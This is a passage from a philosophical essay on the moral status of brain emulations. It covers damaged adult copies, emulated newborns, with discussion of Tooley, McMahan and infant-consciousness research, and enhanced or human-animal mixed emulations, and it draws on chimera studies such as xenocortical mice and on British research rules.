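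This also limits the donor's authority. Patients can refuse treatment in advance for themselves, but a donor who signed a form telling the laboratory to delete any bad copy may have been deciding for somebody else. The donor still has a strong interest in the scan, because scanning destroys the brain. Sandberg told Live Science that this makes the procedure equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. After a failed build, the scan may be the donor's only remaining chance of being emulated successfully. Repairing the damaged copy doesn't use up the scan, so the donor's family could still ask for a new attempt.

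Trying to repair a damaged emulation could create more damaged emulations than it cures. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, and engineers keep the damaged adult paused while they test each patch on a running copy. On average they will produce four failed copies before the first success, and any failed copy that can feel has as good a claim to repair as the original. Engineers could produce fewer failed copies by checking patches without running them. They could also patch the original directly and restore its earlier state if a patch made it worse, although each restoration would erase whatever it had become since.

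The strength of the claim should therefore depend on the prospects of repair. If a tested patch is ready, the laboratory should not withhold it to save an hour of computing. If repair would take another twenty years of neuroscience, the laboratory may owe the damaged adult only comfort or a pause, and a reassessment when methods improve. In either case it should keep the scan. Deleting it to save disk space could destroy the adult's only chance of recovery, and deleting it to escape the duty of repair would be worse.

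The prospect of repair is also a reason not to delete a damaged adult. Accounts that base the right to life on foresight give it no protection, because it can't look ahead. But if engineers could restore it, deletion would deprive it of years of life as a person, whether or not it can imagine them. The repaired adult would remember nothing of the damaged period, which might suggest that the benefit goes to somebody else. But patients who recover from a coma don't remember it either, and we still think their doctors saved them. The repaired adult would also share the damaged one's old memories, language and temperament, which is a good deal of continuity.

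A welfare code would let the laboratory delete a damaged emulation whenever treatment cost too much, just as owners may euthanize sick animals. This is hard to defend when the laboratory can store the emulation indefinitely, along with a record of what an undamaged version would look like.

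## Emulations of infants

An emulation of a newborn is an undamaged copy of a brain that hasn't learned much yet, and it would grow out of its helplessness if someone ran it with suitable care. For now, though, it can do less than an ordinary adult macaque, which finds food, keeps track of its rivals and learns from its mistakes, while a newborn can't reach for a toy. The law nevertheless treats killing a living baby as homicide and lets laboratories kill macaques under licence. People defend this difference with several arguments, some of which apply to emulations better than others.

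### The argument from potential

The most familiar reason is that a baby will grow up. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ordinary adults have a right to life because they have some property, such as awareness of themselves over time.
2. Anything that will come to have that property in the normal course of its development has a right to life now.
3. A healthy newborn will come to have it in that way.
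4. So a healthy newborn has a right to life now.

The macaque gets no right from this argument, because it won't become a person however well its keepers treat it. Tooley, in *Abortion and Infanticide*, calls the second premise the potentiality principle and explains why it attracts people who can't say which property gives adults their right to life. They only need to know that adults have such a property and that babies will acquire it.

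The potential to gain a right later doesn't usually give someone that right now. The heir to a throne can't sign laws yet, and a medical student can't prescribe. Someone who bases rights on potential can answer that those powers come with a position, whereas a right to life protects a being's own future, and a baby has more life ahead than most adults.

Tooley answers the objection that a baby can have a right to an estate by saying that the child will have the right when it grows up, and that until then nobody else has it. This may concede more than he intended, because if nobody else may spend the estate in the meantime, perhaps nobody else may end the child's life either. Tooley would presumably reply that a baby who dies never becomes the adult who could complain.

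### Tooley's kitten

In his main argument against the potentiality principle, Tooley imagines a chemical that would make a kitten injected with it grow into a cat that could think and talk as adult humans do. He agrees that such a cat would have a right to life. But he thinks the chemical's existence wouldn't make it any more wrong than it is now to kill a newborn kitten instead of injecting it.

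Tooley then argues that stopping a process before it finishes is no worse than never starting it, provided that starting and stopping it both take almost no effort, the motives are the same, and only the final outcome matters morally. He supports this with the case of Jones, who wants Smith dead. Jones could shoot Smith, or could notice that a bomb is about to kill Smith and gladly say nothing. Tooley sees no significant moral difference between the two.

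Tooley then imagines that somebody injects a kitten by accident. If it wasn't seriously wrong to withhold the injection, he argues, it isn't seriously wrong to kill the kitten before it has become a person. A human baby has the same potential as that kitten, and Tooley considers it irrelevant that the baby has had it from the beginning and the kitten only since the injection. He concludes that potential can't be what makes it wrong to kill a baby, and suggests that the law could permit infanticide for a period such as the first week.

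The comparison with Jones and Smith is a weak point in the argument. Smith has a right to life whether Jones shoots or keeps quiet, but the dispute is about whether the injected kitten has one. Anyone who thinks potential matters will say that the injection gave the kitten that right.

Opponents of Tooley also need to explain why the uninjected kitten has no such right. They can draw on Vallicella's *Does the Potentiality Argument Prove Too Much?*, which distinguishes an egg cell's passive potential to unite with a sperm from a potential to become a person. Similarly, an ordinary kitten might have only the potential to be turned by outside intervention into something that would become a person. People could then leave ordinary kittens as they are but would have to treat an injected one like a baby. This result is strange, though perhaps less so if we imagine living with a kitten that will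 be able to talk in two years.

### When an operator supplies every input

This reply to Tooley depends on distinguishing a being's own development from changes that others make to it. An emulated newborn may seem to have no development of its own, since an operator must supply its electricity and everything it sees, hears and feels.

But constant dependence on outside input can't distinguish the emulation from a living baby, which would die within days if nobody fed it. A baby may even need incoming signals to stay awake. Frohlich and Bayne (2024), in *Markers of consciousness in infants*, report that spinal anaesthesia, which blocks signals from the body, puts young infants into a sleep-like state.

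The role of the input matters more. A baby's brain uses milk and lullabies to build itself into a brain that can talk, following rules it already has, whereas the kitten's chemical supplies the rules. By this test, the emulated newborn resembles the baby if its program includes rules for growth. It resembles the kitten if its program is only a snapshot of a newborn's wiring, which engineers would have to rewrite month by month.

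The test case assumes a program that can grow. A real project might well produce a snapshot that can't, because a baby's brain roughly doubles in volume in its first year and modellers already struggle to copy how connections change in adult brains. An emulated newborn with growth rules would come closer than an adult emulation to having what Liao calls the genetic basis for moral agency.

A company could exploit the distinction by keeping the growth rules in a separate file until it wanted an adult, and claiming that the newborn had no potential of its own and that loading the file would be an injection. It is hard to believe that the newborn's right to life depends on how files are arranged. If the company already has rules that fit this emulation, withholding them seems more like refusing to feed a baby than like declining to enhance a kitten. That comparison weakens the more work engineers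 would have to do to write the rules.

### McMahan's time-relative interests

McMahan counts a being's future differently. In *The Ethics of Killing*, he argues that the strength of a being's present interest in staying alive depends on how much good its future would contain and how closely its present mind is connected to the mind that would enjoy that good. Memories, plans and a lasting character strengthen the connection. He calls this a time-relative interest because it can change as the being develops.

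A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this affects infants. It multiplies the good in each future by the strength of the connection, rated from 0 to 1.

| | Good in the future | Connection to it | Present interest in living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-year-old human | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Newborn | 80 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Ordinary monkey | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |

The newborn has the most to gain from living, but its present interest is only slightly greater than the monkey's. If the monkey's connection were 0.7, its interest would be 4.2, which is greater than the newborn's.

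McMahan's account explains why many people think it is worse to die at twenty than at birth. Its implications for killing are much harder to accept. McMahan thinks a newborn is below his threshold of respect, so the wrongness of killing it depends on its interests. He imagines a healthy newborn whose mother has just died and who has no other family, in a hospital where three five-year-olds need organs. His account seems to permit killing the baby to save them, and he admits that this makes him seriously uneasy.

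An emulated newborn could face the same danger when computing power is scarce. If a server could run either the newborn or three emulated five-year-olds, McMahan's account would seem to favour deleting the newborn. Storing the newborn would usually avoid the choice, which is a reason to insist on storage but doesn't make the account easier to accept.

The time-relative interest account gives much stronger protection against injury. If an operator damages the newborn and then lets it grow up, the resulting adult has to live with the damage, and that adult's interests count in full. If the operator also prevents the newborn from growing up, no such adult will exist. Relying on time-relative interests alone therefore gives operators a reason to keep infants from maturing.

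### Person-rearing relationships

The philosophers Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum try to explain why a baby has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities. They argue that a baby can take part in a relationship in which someone is raising it to be a person. When a father and a baby exchange noises, he is leading it towards conversation, so the baby is already doing an incomplete version of something that persons do, while a dog that barks back is not. The difference is like that between a pupil who hits wrong keys at a first piano lesson and a cat that walks across the keyboard.

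On this account, status depends on the capacity to take part in relationships, so an orphan has the same status as a child with devoted parents. A laboratory could not deny its emulations that status by keeping visitors away so that no relationship can form. An emulated newborn that could respond to a carer would qualify even if nobody ever spoke to it.

Some people talk to their dogs as if raising children. Jaworska and Tannenbaum have to explain why that doesn't give the dogs a person's status, and they do so partly by appealing to what a being needs in order to flourish. Timmerman and Fischer (2019), in *The Problem with Person‐Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, argue that this reliance on flourishing is a good reason to reject the account, which they say has to define flourishing by either a species norm or a being's intrinsic potential.

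Neither definition gives the emulated newborn independent support. The newborn has no biological species, and its intrinsic potential depends on the same questions about growth rules. The account does add the important point that the newborn would need somebody to raise it and a virtual body through which to respond, as well as a program that can grow.

### What newborns probably experience

Whether a newborn can suffer now is a separate question from what its future holds. In *Consciousness in the cradle*, Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues (2023) favour the early-onset view, that consciousness is probably present at or soon after birth and may begin in the last three months of pregnancy. The alternative is the late-onset view, that consciousness requires abilities a child is unlikely to have before its first birthday.

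Babies can't report their experiences, so researchers look for patterns of brain activity that accompany consciousness in adults. In one test, they play groups of five tones in which the fifth differs from the first four. After several groups, the listener expects the odd tone, so five identical tones come as a surprise. Noticing this requires tracking the pattern across groups. Passos-Ferreira explains in *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?* that attentive adults show a late brain response to the surprise, while comatose and sleeping adults don't. Researchers have found similar responses in three-month-olds and in babies less than a week old.

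Brain scans of newborns show early forms of two networks found in adults, one used for attending to the world and the other for letting the mind wander. As in adults, one tends to become less active when the other becomes more active. By five months, attending to one face stops babies from noticing a second face for about 1.2 seconds. In adults, the same effect lasts a fraction of a second and occurs only if they consciously saw the first item.

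Some evidence suggests that consciousness begins later in infancy. In adults, four dots around a briefly shown object can prevent them from consciously seeing it, apparently by disrupting feedback between visual areas. The dots don't have this effect on babies under seven months, who may lack this feedback. According to several theories, it is necessary for conscious vision. Passos-Ferreira still thinks the case for consciousness in newborns is strong, though not conclusive. *Cluster kinds and the developmental origins of consciousness* (2024) supports combining many markers of consciousness but notes that some of them suggest a late onset.

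In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) asked 247 people at two consciousness conferences about newborns and infants. Of these, 75% said newborns are typically conscious, and 9% disagreed. 87% said a newborn has experiences with an emotional quality. Only 13% thought self-consciousness begins at or before birth, while 49% thought it begins after six months. The respondents chose to take part, and a majority can be wrong, but the results support treating newborns as sentient and probably not yet aware of themselves over time.

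In the same survey, only 39% thought that some future AI systems would be conscious. This suggests that people would doubt an emulated newborn's consciousness more because it is software than because it is a baby. Engineers could play it the five tones and look for the late response. A match would be good evidence that they had copied the relevant circuits, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue.

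In infants, pain is harder to establish than consciousness. Frohlich and Bayne point out that researchers have no well-confirmed way to tell whether a young infant feels pain or its nervous system only registers harm. Doctors had to decide what to do about infant pain without such a method.

### How surgery without anaesthesia ended

In the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns without adequate anaesthesia. Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues (2017), in *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, cite a report on operations to close a blood vessel near the heart. In 77% of cases, the babies received only muscle relaxants, sometimes with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. The relaxants left them unable to struggle or cry.

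Yuki and colleagues attribute the practice to a belief that newborns couldn't feel pain. *Fetal Pain*, a more recent review, says that many clinicians cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that babies were insensitive to pain. Both may have played a part, since doubting that a patient needs a drug makes it easier to worry about its risks.

In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues tested the practice on 16 premature babies who needed this operation. All received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and half also received fentanyl, a strong opiate. The babies without fentanyl had higher levels of stress hormones for up to 24 hours, needed more help with breathing and had more complications. In a second trial of 36 newborns, those given the anaesthetic halothane also did better than those who weren't.

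Research alone did not change practice. *To know where we came from* (Andersen, 2020) gives as much credit to personal stories as to research, including Jill Lawson's. She publicised the case of her premature son Jeffrey, who had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died.

Stress hormones don't prove that a baby feels pain, because the body can release them without any experience. Anand's trials were persuasive partly because anaesthesia also made the babies healthier, which gave doctors a reason to use it whatever they thought about infant experience. A virtual painkiller might make no difference to how well an emulation runs, so an operator who doubted that the emulated newborn felt anything would have only its possible pain as a reason to use one. But the drug's risks, which once made doctors hesitate, should be much smaller in a program that operators can restore from a backup.

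### What neglect could cost

An operator could keep an emulated newborn free of pain and still seriously harm it by leaving it alone. The best evidence for this comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, a randomised trial of foster care for children in Romanian institutions. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, the trial began in 2001 with 136 children from six institutions, aged 22 months on average. Researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to trained foster families and which would stay in institutions. They also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

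Half of the 136 children went to foster care. In *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (2007), Charles Nelson and colleagues reported that the average IQ at four and a half years was 73 in the group assigned to institutional care, 81 in the foster group and 109 among children who had never lived in an institution. Assignment to the first two groups was random, so foster care probably caused the eight-point difference between them. The 28-point gap between the foster group and the third group is harder to interpret, because the children in these groups may have differed in other ways from the start.

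Later results are mixed. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports a benefit at 16. But *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, a follow-up at an average age of 22.6, found that the foster group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the institutional group. Some children also moved between institutions and families, which made the groups less distinct and probably makes the trial underestimate the effects of staying in an institution.

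The time spent in institutions seems to matter too. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that another study, of Romanian children adopted abroad, found a sharp change at six months. Children who had spent less time than that in institutions were largely unaffected. The study did not assign children at random, so the six-month figure is less secure than the Bucharest results.

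An emulated newborn running at ten times normal speed would live through six months in about 18 days, and at a thousand times normal speed in less than four and a half hours. No human carer could talk to it at those speeds. A technician who left it running alone at full speed overnight could do it as much harm as a bad orphanage. Either the newborn has to run at its carer's pace, or its carer has to be another emulation running at the same speed.

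An experiment that compared a deprived copy of the emulated newborn with a well-raised one would be more precise than any study of children, because the copies would start out identical. But the laboratory would be creating the neglect it wanted to measure, whereas the Bucharest researchers could say that the children they studied were already in institutions when the trial began.

### Permanent infancy

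Suppose a company sells emulated babies to people who want a baby that never grows up. It runs each newborn through a pleasant day, then restores the file saved that morning. The baby is never hungry, frightened or alone. A welfare code would give no grounds to object, except perhaps that the baby misses the pleasures of growing up.

Pausing is less troubling if it ends, because the newborn can still have its whole life later, though the people who loved it may be old by then. A reset erases what the newborn has learned, so one that has begun to recognise a voice has to start again. Repeated resets could take away an entire adult life while leaving the baby content at every moment. An account based on time-relative interests gives this loss little weight, because the newborn is only weakly connected to the adult it could become. The argument from potential explains the loss better, as does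 the idea that a baby needs to grow up to flourish.

The nearest medical case is that of a severely disabled girl known as Ashley. In 2004, when she was six, doctors in Seattle began a treatment that included high doses of oestrogen to stop her growing and surgery to remove her womb and breast buds. Two of the doctors, Daniel Gunther and Douglas Diekema, defended limiting growth in *Attenuating Growth in Children With Profound Developmental Disability* (2006). Ashley's parents said that a smaller body would make it easier to carry her and include her in family life. Disability groups objected that the doctors had altered a child to suit her carers, when the family could have had better equipment and help.

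Ashley's doctors expected her mind to remain like an infant's whatever they did. They limited the growth of her body, and could argue that this would make her more comfortable. The company would be stopping a mind from maturing, so it couldn't use that defence. Even people who approve of Ashley's treatment therefore have good reason to object to the resets.

The case also shows why carers shouldn't make such decisions alone. A hospital ethics committee had approved the treatment, but in 2007 the state's disability watchdog concluded that the hospital should have obtained a court order before sterilising Ashley, and the hospital accepted this. Her parents seem to have acted out of love. A company with customers for permanent babies would have much worse motives, so outside approval would be even more important.

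A designer could avoid resets by making an emulated infant without any growth rules. Nobody would then interrupt its development, and the designer could say that this infant could never have grown up. This makes it difficult to show that the infant has been wronged. Lawmakers could still forbid anyone to make such an infant, as they could forbid breeding animals that are bound to be unhealthy. They would not first have to prove that the individual could have had a better life.

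### Rights that grow with the child

A newborn can be fully protected without being treated like an adult. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, gives every child an inherent right to life and requires states to ensure the child's survival and development as far as possible, but it doesn't give babies the right to choose their own doctors. Under Article 5, parents should give direction and guidance in a manner consistent with the child's "evolving capacities". A child who can form views may express them under Article 12, and those views carry more weight as the child matures.

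A child is fully protected from being killed or abused from the start, but gains control over its own life gradually. This differs from a sliding scale of moral status, because killing a two-year-old is no less serious than killing a ten-year-old, even though the ten-year-old has more say over its life.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child defines a child as a human being under eighteen, so it probably doesn't cover emulations. Its approach would suit an emulated newborn well, but a fixed age of majority would not. An emulation running at 24 times normal speed would live through eighteen years in nine months, while one that spent a decade in storage would be ten years older by the calendar and no more mature. A court could instead count only the time an emulation had experienced, or assess what it could understand.

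If only capacities determined how much say an emulated newborn had, an operator could keep control of it forever by repeatedly resetting it so that its capacities never developed. The right to development rules this out. A guardian could have wide authority over how the newborn grows up, but no authority to prevent it from growing up.

### Who could consent to the scan

Known methods of scanning a brain in enough detail to emulate it destroy the brain. An adult might choose this, but a newborn can't, and parents have no authority to volunteer a living child for a procedure that kills it. With these methods, then, only infants who have already died could be scanned. Parents can allow doctors to use a dead child's organs or tissue, and similar permission could cover a scan.

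Grieving parents may hope to get their child back, but if each run of a scan creates a new individual, the emulation would be more like a twin born after the child's death. Someone independent of the laboratory should explain this before the parents give permission. Healthy brains would also be scarce, since infants who die often have brain damage from a lack of oxygen or a very premature birth, so a project that aimed to emulate a healthy newborn might produce a damaged one.

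The parents' permission concerns the dead child, so it can't settle whether the laboratory may create the emulation. Chomanski points out that making an emulation imposes extreme vulnerability on it without its consent. Adults often become somewhat vulnerable, as when they board a plane or fall in love, but they choose to do so and rarely give someone else control over their whole existence.

Nobody consents to being born, so a lack of consent can't by itself rule out creating an emulated newborn. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects for a man who wants one. If the man accepts, he will control a hidden device that can change the child's mood and intelligence, or kill the child, at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for the man to accept if everyone reliably acts justly, but not if people are selfish and cruel.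 Real operators fall between these extremes, so whether a laboratory may start the newborn depends on whether anyone could stop it from misusing its control. The laboratory should have to name a carer and an independent guardian before it runs the program, because the newborn will need both from its first minute.

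## Enhanced animal emulations and animal-human mixtures

A newborn human emulation would acquire language and plans as it grew up, but a macaque emulation won't, however long it runs. Engineers could add them, or build a similar mind from human parts. The result would be neither an ordinary animal nor an ordinary person, and its makers would have to decide which set of rules applied to it.

### Three routes to the same mind

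Engineers could make an "enhanced monkey" by adding newly written circuits for language and planning to a macaque emulation. They could make a "mixed monkey" by instead adding modelled parts of a human brain, such as its language areas and frontal lobes. They could also make a "reduced human" by removing abilities from a human emulation until it could do no more than the two monkeys.

The mixed monkey might be easier to make than the enhanced monkey, because nobody knows how to write circuits for language from scratch, but a scan of a human brain already includes them. The difficulty would be connecting the human and macaque parts. Human language areas develop alongside the rest of a human brain, so they might not be able to process signals from a macaque's brain.

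If all three emulations talk like a four-year-old, plan about a week ahead and feel pain equally strongly, then, as with the damaged adult, origin alone is a poor reason to protect one more than another. Anyone applying a rule based on human origin would also have to argue about the mixed monkey's percentage of human origin.

Their histories still matter as evidence. If the enhanced monkey got its language from a program trained on human writing, it might beg a technician to stop because people in pain write such things, whatever the macaque part of it felt. Engineers could test this by changing the activity in its pain circuits, without giving the language program any other information about the change, and seeing whether the complaints changed too. The mixed monkey's words would be more promising evidence because they would come from circuits that a person once used to report feelings,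 but those circuits would now be receiving a macaque's signals. A court could reasonably ask for more tests of one emulation than another, and protect them equally if they passed.

An emulation's history also matters for judging what its makers did. A laboratory that took a running emulation of a healthy person and stripped out its foresight would have committed a terrible assault. If the laboratory had instead edited the stored scan before running anything, nobody would have lost an ability, although the donor might be appalled. The two reduced emulations could still be identical and need the same care.

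### Mice with a human cortex

The nearest real cases are the "xenocortical mice" that Konstantin Kaganovsky, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues at Stanford reported in *Nature* on 16 September 2026. The team bred the mice without much of their cortex and grew human brain tissue in the empty space. According to Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026), Pașca hopes to use them to study schizophrenia, epilepsy, profound autism and cerebral palsy, because scientists can almost never get living human brain tissue.

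Earlier transplants were smaller. Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022), in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, put organoids into the brains of newborn rats. The human neurons joined the rats' circuits, and activating those neurons with light could make the rats seek a reward. But human neurons mature about 20 times more slowly than a mouse's, so by the time they are ready to connect, the animal's own cells have already made most of the connections.

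Cottier's *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds* describes how the Stanford team reduced competition from the mouse's own brain tissue. They deleted a gene in mouse embryos that controls the formation of the cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The resulting mice, which the researchers call apallial, were born with about half the normal brain volume. When the pups were about ten days old, the team placed four organoids in each one's skull, with about 100,000 neurons per organoid. Within a few months these had grown to roughly four million neurons and had sent fibres as far as the spinal cord.

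EconoTimes' *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice’s Cortical Tissue* bases its headline figure on scans of seven mice three months after the transplant. The figure makes the mice sound much more human than they are. NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that the mice lost about 14 million of their own neurons and gained about four million human ones. If an ordinary mouse has about 70 million neurons, a xenocortical mouse has about 60 million, and only 7% of them are human. Pașca says the human cells "don't know where up and down really is", and they do not form the orderly layers of a normal cortex.

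Even the apallial mice moved about surprisingly well, but they had trouble with memory. In a Y-shaped maze, a mouse that remembers where it has just been tends to try a different arm. Ordinary mice and mice with human grafts did better than chance on this test, while apallial mice without grafts did not. The grafted mice also got on better with other mice than the apallial ones did, and their spontaneous behaviour fell between that of apallial and ordinary mice.

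According to EconoTimes, the researchers say their results don't establish whether the human neurons were necessary or sufficient for any particular behaviour, and they don't claim that these neurons did any of the mouse's thinking. A graft might help by supporting the mouse cells around it. Simon Schäfer, an organoid researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, thinks the team documented the connections between graft and mouse well but didn't show that they do anything. Moritz Helmstaedter, who maps brain wiring at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, calls the animal "a highly artificial construct" and doubts that anyone can yet tell whether it reproduces properties of a human brain.

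The grafts produced von Economo neurons, which scientists associate with social behaviour in primates, elephants and dolphins, and which nobody had seen in organoids grown in a dish. This is a striking result, but it doesn't show that the mice had a richer social life than other mice. On present evidence, the grafts partly repaired the mice but did not enhance them.

An older experiment with human cells is a better example of enhancement. Loike's *When Does a Smart Mouse Become Human?* describes how Steve Goldman and colleagues transplanted immature human glial cells, which support neurons and affect their connections, into mouse pups. The altered mice outperformed normal mice almost fourfold in a variety of cognitive tests. Because the transplanted cells weren't neurons, counting human neurons would have missed the enhancement. *Transplantation of Human Brain Organoids*, a review of such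 work, concludes that improvements in particular brain functions are a more pressing ethical question than "conscious" chimeras (conscious animals with cells from two species).

One experiment shows why researchers want grafted mice to resemble humans, and how the resemblance harms the mice. The team lowered the oxygen in the air over an hour and then kept the mice at 5% oxygen for five hours. Ordinary mice withstand this well, but two days later the grafted mice were walking abnormally. They may therefore be a better model of cerebral palsy, because they are easier to injure in the way that babies are.

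### Who watched over the experiment

Stanford's stem cell and animal care committees reviewed the work, and the university set up an ethics committee of outsiders. Pașca told Cara (2026), in *Scientists Grew More Human Brain Tissue in a Mouse Than Ever Before*, that this ethics committee included ethicists, legal scholars, patient advocates and neuroscientists, and that he had regularly presented the experiments to it over several years. The people who donated the original cells had consented to the cells being used in transplants.

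The researchers stopped the experiments when the human cells were about six months old. According to NPR, they wanted to stop before the graft could form a connection that researchers on human development treat as a hallmark of consciousness. Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke who served unpaid on the outside committee, agrees with the decision. But she asks whether an animal that has the potential for consciousness, or is developing it, might already have different interests or rights.

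That way of drawing the line is slightly puzzling because most scientists think an ordinary mouse is already conscious. Stopping at six months can't have prevented that, and could only limit what the human tissue added. Existing rules for mice should cover the addition if it was a little more of what a mouse already has, but if it was something new, somebody would need to know what to look for.

Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute worries more about using the technique in larger, longer-lived animals. The Stanford team asks for ethical advice before anyone lets grafts mature longer or tries the technique in primates.

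### When the usual signs of distress change

Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, a post on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, argues that most discussion of such animals has focused on the wrong danger, that human cells might make an animal smarter. In this experiment, the researchers first removed structures that may contribute to feeling and to showing distress, then replaced them with immature tissue from another species. The mice might suffer more, suffer as much but lose the usual ways of showing it, or have unfamiliar experiences nobody knows how to interpret. In each case, a technician who relied on ordinary signs could underestimate the harm.

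The results so far are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it. Ordinary, apallial and grafted mice all pulled away from heat and touch in much the same way, but withdrawal can be a reflex, so this doesn't show that pain felt the same to all of them. In a response to the study, Farahany and the neuroscientist Anil Seth point out that the grafted mice spent less time in the middle of a darkened chamber than either other group, and stood on their hind legs less often than ordinary mice. Researchers usually read both as signs of anxiety. But the grafted mice also differed in coordination, and poor coordination might make a mouse rear less often even if it isn't anxious. This is roughly what Lavazza fears, that a familiar sign remains but nobody can be sure what it means.

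Farahany and Seth propose checking the animals' welfare at preset intervals and letting oversight committees change, pause or stop a study if the familiar signs of welfare become unreliable. Lavazza agrees and wants committees to also count the harm done in producing the animals. The mice lacked half a brain before the transplant, and the breeding programme killed most of their littermates with an intact cortex to keep them from competing with these mice for food.

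For emulations, the same problem would affect recordings as well as behaviour. Suppose engineers have learned that a certain pattern in an ordinary macaque's brain indicates pain. If they then add human frontal lobes, the pattern might indicate something else, because the new regions could dampen the pain, prolong it or turn it into dread. The engineers would have to recalibrate their measurements after every change, and it is not obvious how they could do so without deliberately hurting the emulation. They could at least add regions one at a time and watch for unplanned changes.

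### How current rules sort altered animals

Britain has the clearest system. In 2011 the Academy of Medical Sciences published *Animals Containing Human Material*, after an 18-month inquiry. Writing for the Progress Educational Trust, members of the inquiry say they also commissioned a public dialogue to find out which experiments troubled people. Medical Xpress' *New report examines the use of animals containing human material* (2011) lists the sensitive areas as cognition, reproduction and visible features that people think of as uniquely human. The report sorts experiments into three categories:

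| Category | What puts an experiment in it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | human genes or cells that raise no new issue, as in a mouse with a human tumour | the usual rules for animal research |
| 2 | major changes that may make an animal's brain work more like a human one, especially in large animals; functional human eggs or sperm; human-like appearance or behaviour; human genes or cells in monkeys | extra scrutiny by a national expert body |
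| 3 | enough human brain cells in a monkey to risk human-like behaviour; mixed human-monkey embryos grown past 14 days; breeding that could produce human embryos in an animal | nobody should do it for now |

The great majority of experiments fall into Category 1. Faunalytics' *Animals Containing Human Material* quotes the report as saying that those in Category 3 "raise very strong ethical concerns and lack sufficient scientific justification". The Home Office adopted the scheme (Academy of Medical Sciences, *Government adopts Academy recommendations*) and published the accompanying *Guidance on the use of human material in animals* (2016). The expert body is the Animals in Science Committee, an independent group that advises ministers. A British laboratory wanting to make xenocortical mice would probably have to go to the committee, because replacing most of a cortex is a major change even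 in a small animal.

The rules in the International Society for Stem Cell Research's guidelines, which many laboratories follow voluntarily, depend more on when researchers add the human cells. For transplants into animals after birth, as at Stanford, the guidelines require additional expert review and continued monitoring. Cells added to an early embryo can end up anywhere in the body, including throughout the brain, so the guidelines require specialised review for letting such an embryo develop in an animal's womb. They prohibit both placing a mixed embryo in the womb of a human or an ape and breeding animals that might carry human eggs or sperm.

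In *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021), a committee of the US National Academies concluded that existing oversight of this research was adequate for the time being and that regulators should reassess it as the science advanced. Unlike the British report, this one did not propose a set of categories.

The rules are strictest for primates everywhere, for both scientific and sentimental reasons. The Transmitter's *Is it time to worry about brain chimeras* points out that human neurons mature at a pace much closer to that of primate neurons than mouse neurons, so a primate's brain could accommodate them better. Laws and regulations widely prohibit human-primate brain chimeras, and nobody can make one yet, but the article treats them as a possibility that people have to face.

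None of these rules would stop anyone from making the enhanced monkey, because doing so involves no human cells, embryo or womb. The mixed monkey contains no human cells either, only a program based on some. If legislators extended the British categories to software by asking about human material, they would probably forbid the mixed monkey and ignore the enhanced one, though the two could be equally able. It would be better to ask what an emulation might become able to do, which would put both in Category 3. The phrase "human-like behaviour" in the British rules is already a step towards this.

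### Streiffer on raising an animal's status

In *At the Edge of Humanity* (2005), the philosopher Robert Streiffer asks what is wrong with putting human stem cells into animal embryos if doing so might raise the resulting animal's moral status. He doesn't think raising a being's status is necessarily bad for it. His concern is that researchers, who make these animals in order to experiment on them, would probably go on treating them as laboratory animals. If an animal had acquired a status like that of a human adult, this treatment would wrong it very seriously.

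Benefiting someone doesn't create a right to abuse them. A laboratory therefore can't claim that the monkey has no complaint because, without the project, it would have been an ordinary monkey with a duller life and the same experiments, or wouldn't have existed. Similarly, parents who have a child in order to sell its labour can't defend themselves by saying that the child is glad to be alive.

Under Streiffer's argument, whether it is wrong to make the monkey depends on conditions that could change. If a laboratory had bound itself to stop experimenting and look after the monkey as soon as it qualified as a person, his objection would largely disappear, but so would most laboratories' reasons for making one. A company that wanted to test a drug on a talking monkey could not do so once the monkey qualified, and might be tempted to keep its abilities just below that threshold.

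Because nobody knew which transplants would raise an animal's status, Streiffer recommended either ending the development of chimeric embryos early or restricting the use of human stem cells that can become any kind of tissue. A similar precaution is possible with emulations, because engineers can write and inspect an emulation of an enhanced monkey without running it. Until somebody starts the program, there is no one to wrong, so starting it should require a committee's permission.

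### Enhancement and "humanization"

Julian Koplin argues in *Human-Animal Chimeras: The Moral Insignificance of Uniquely Human Capacities* (2019) that becoming more human is different from gaining moral status. People who worry about "humanizing" animals by creating chimeras often treat the two as the same. Koplin argues that some uniquely human mental abilities don't matter morally, that other animals share some of the abilities that do, and that an ability's being unique to humans is no evidence that it matters.

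Only humans can do long division, but a macaque that learned it would not gain a stronger claim to life. Pain and attachment to a companion matter a great deal, and macaques have both. Engineers could also enhance an emulation in ways that made it less like a human. They might give a macaque perfect memory of every moment, so that one painful experiment would stay with it for life. This could be far worse for the monkey than a slight ability to use grammar, but a regulator watching for human-like behaviour might not notice it.

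Koplin's argument is a good reason to replace "human-like" with a list of capacities that matter, such as foresight and the ability to suffer in new ways, though it doesn't settle which capacities belong on the list. "Human-like" shouldn't be the test, but it may still be useful as a rough warning sign, because people know more about what humans need than about what an unfamiliar mind needs.

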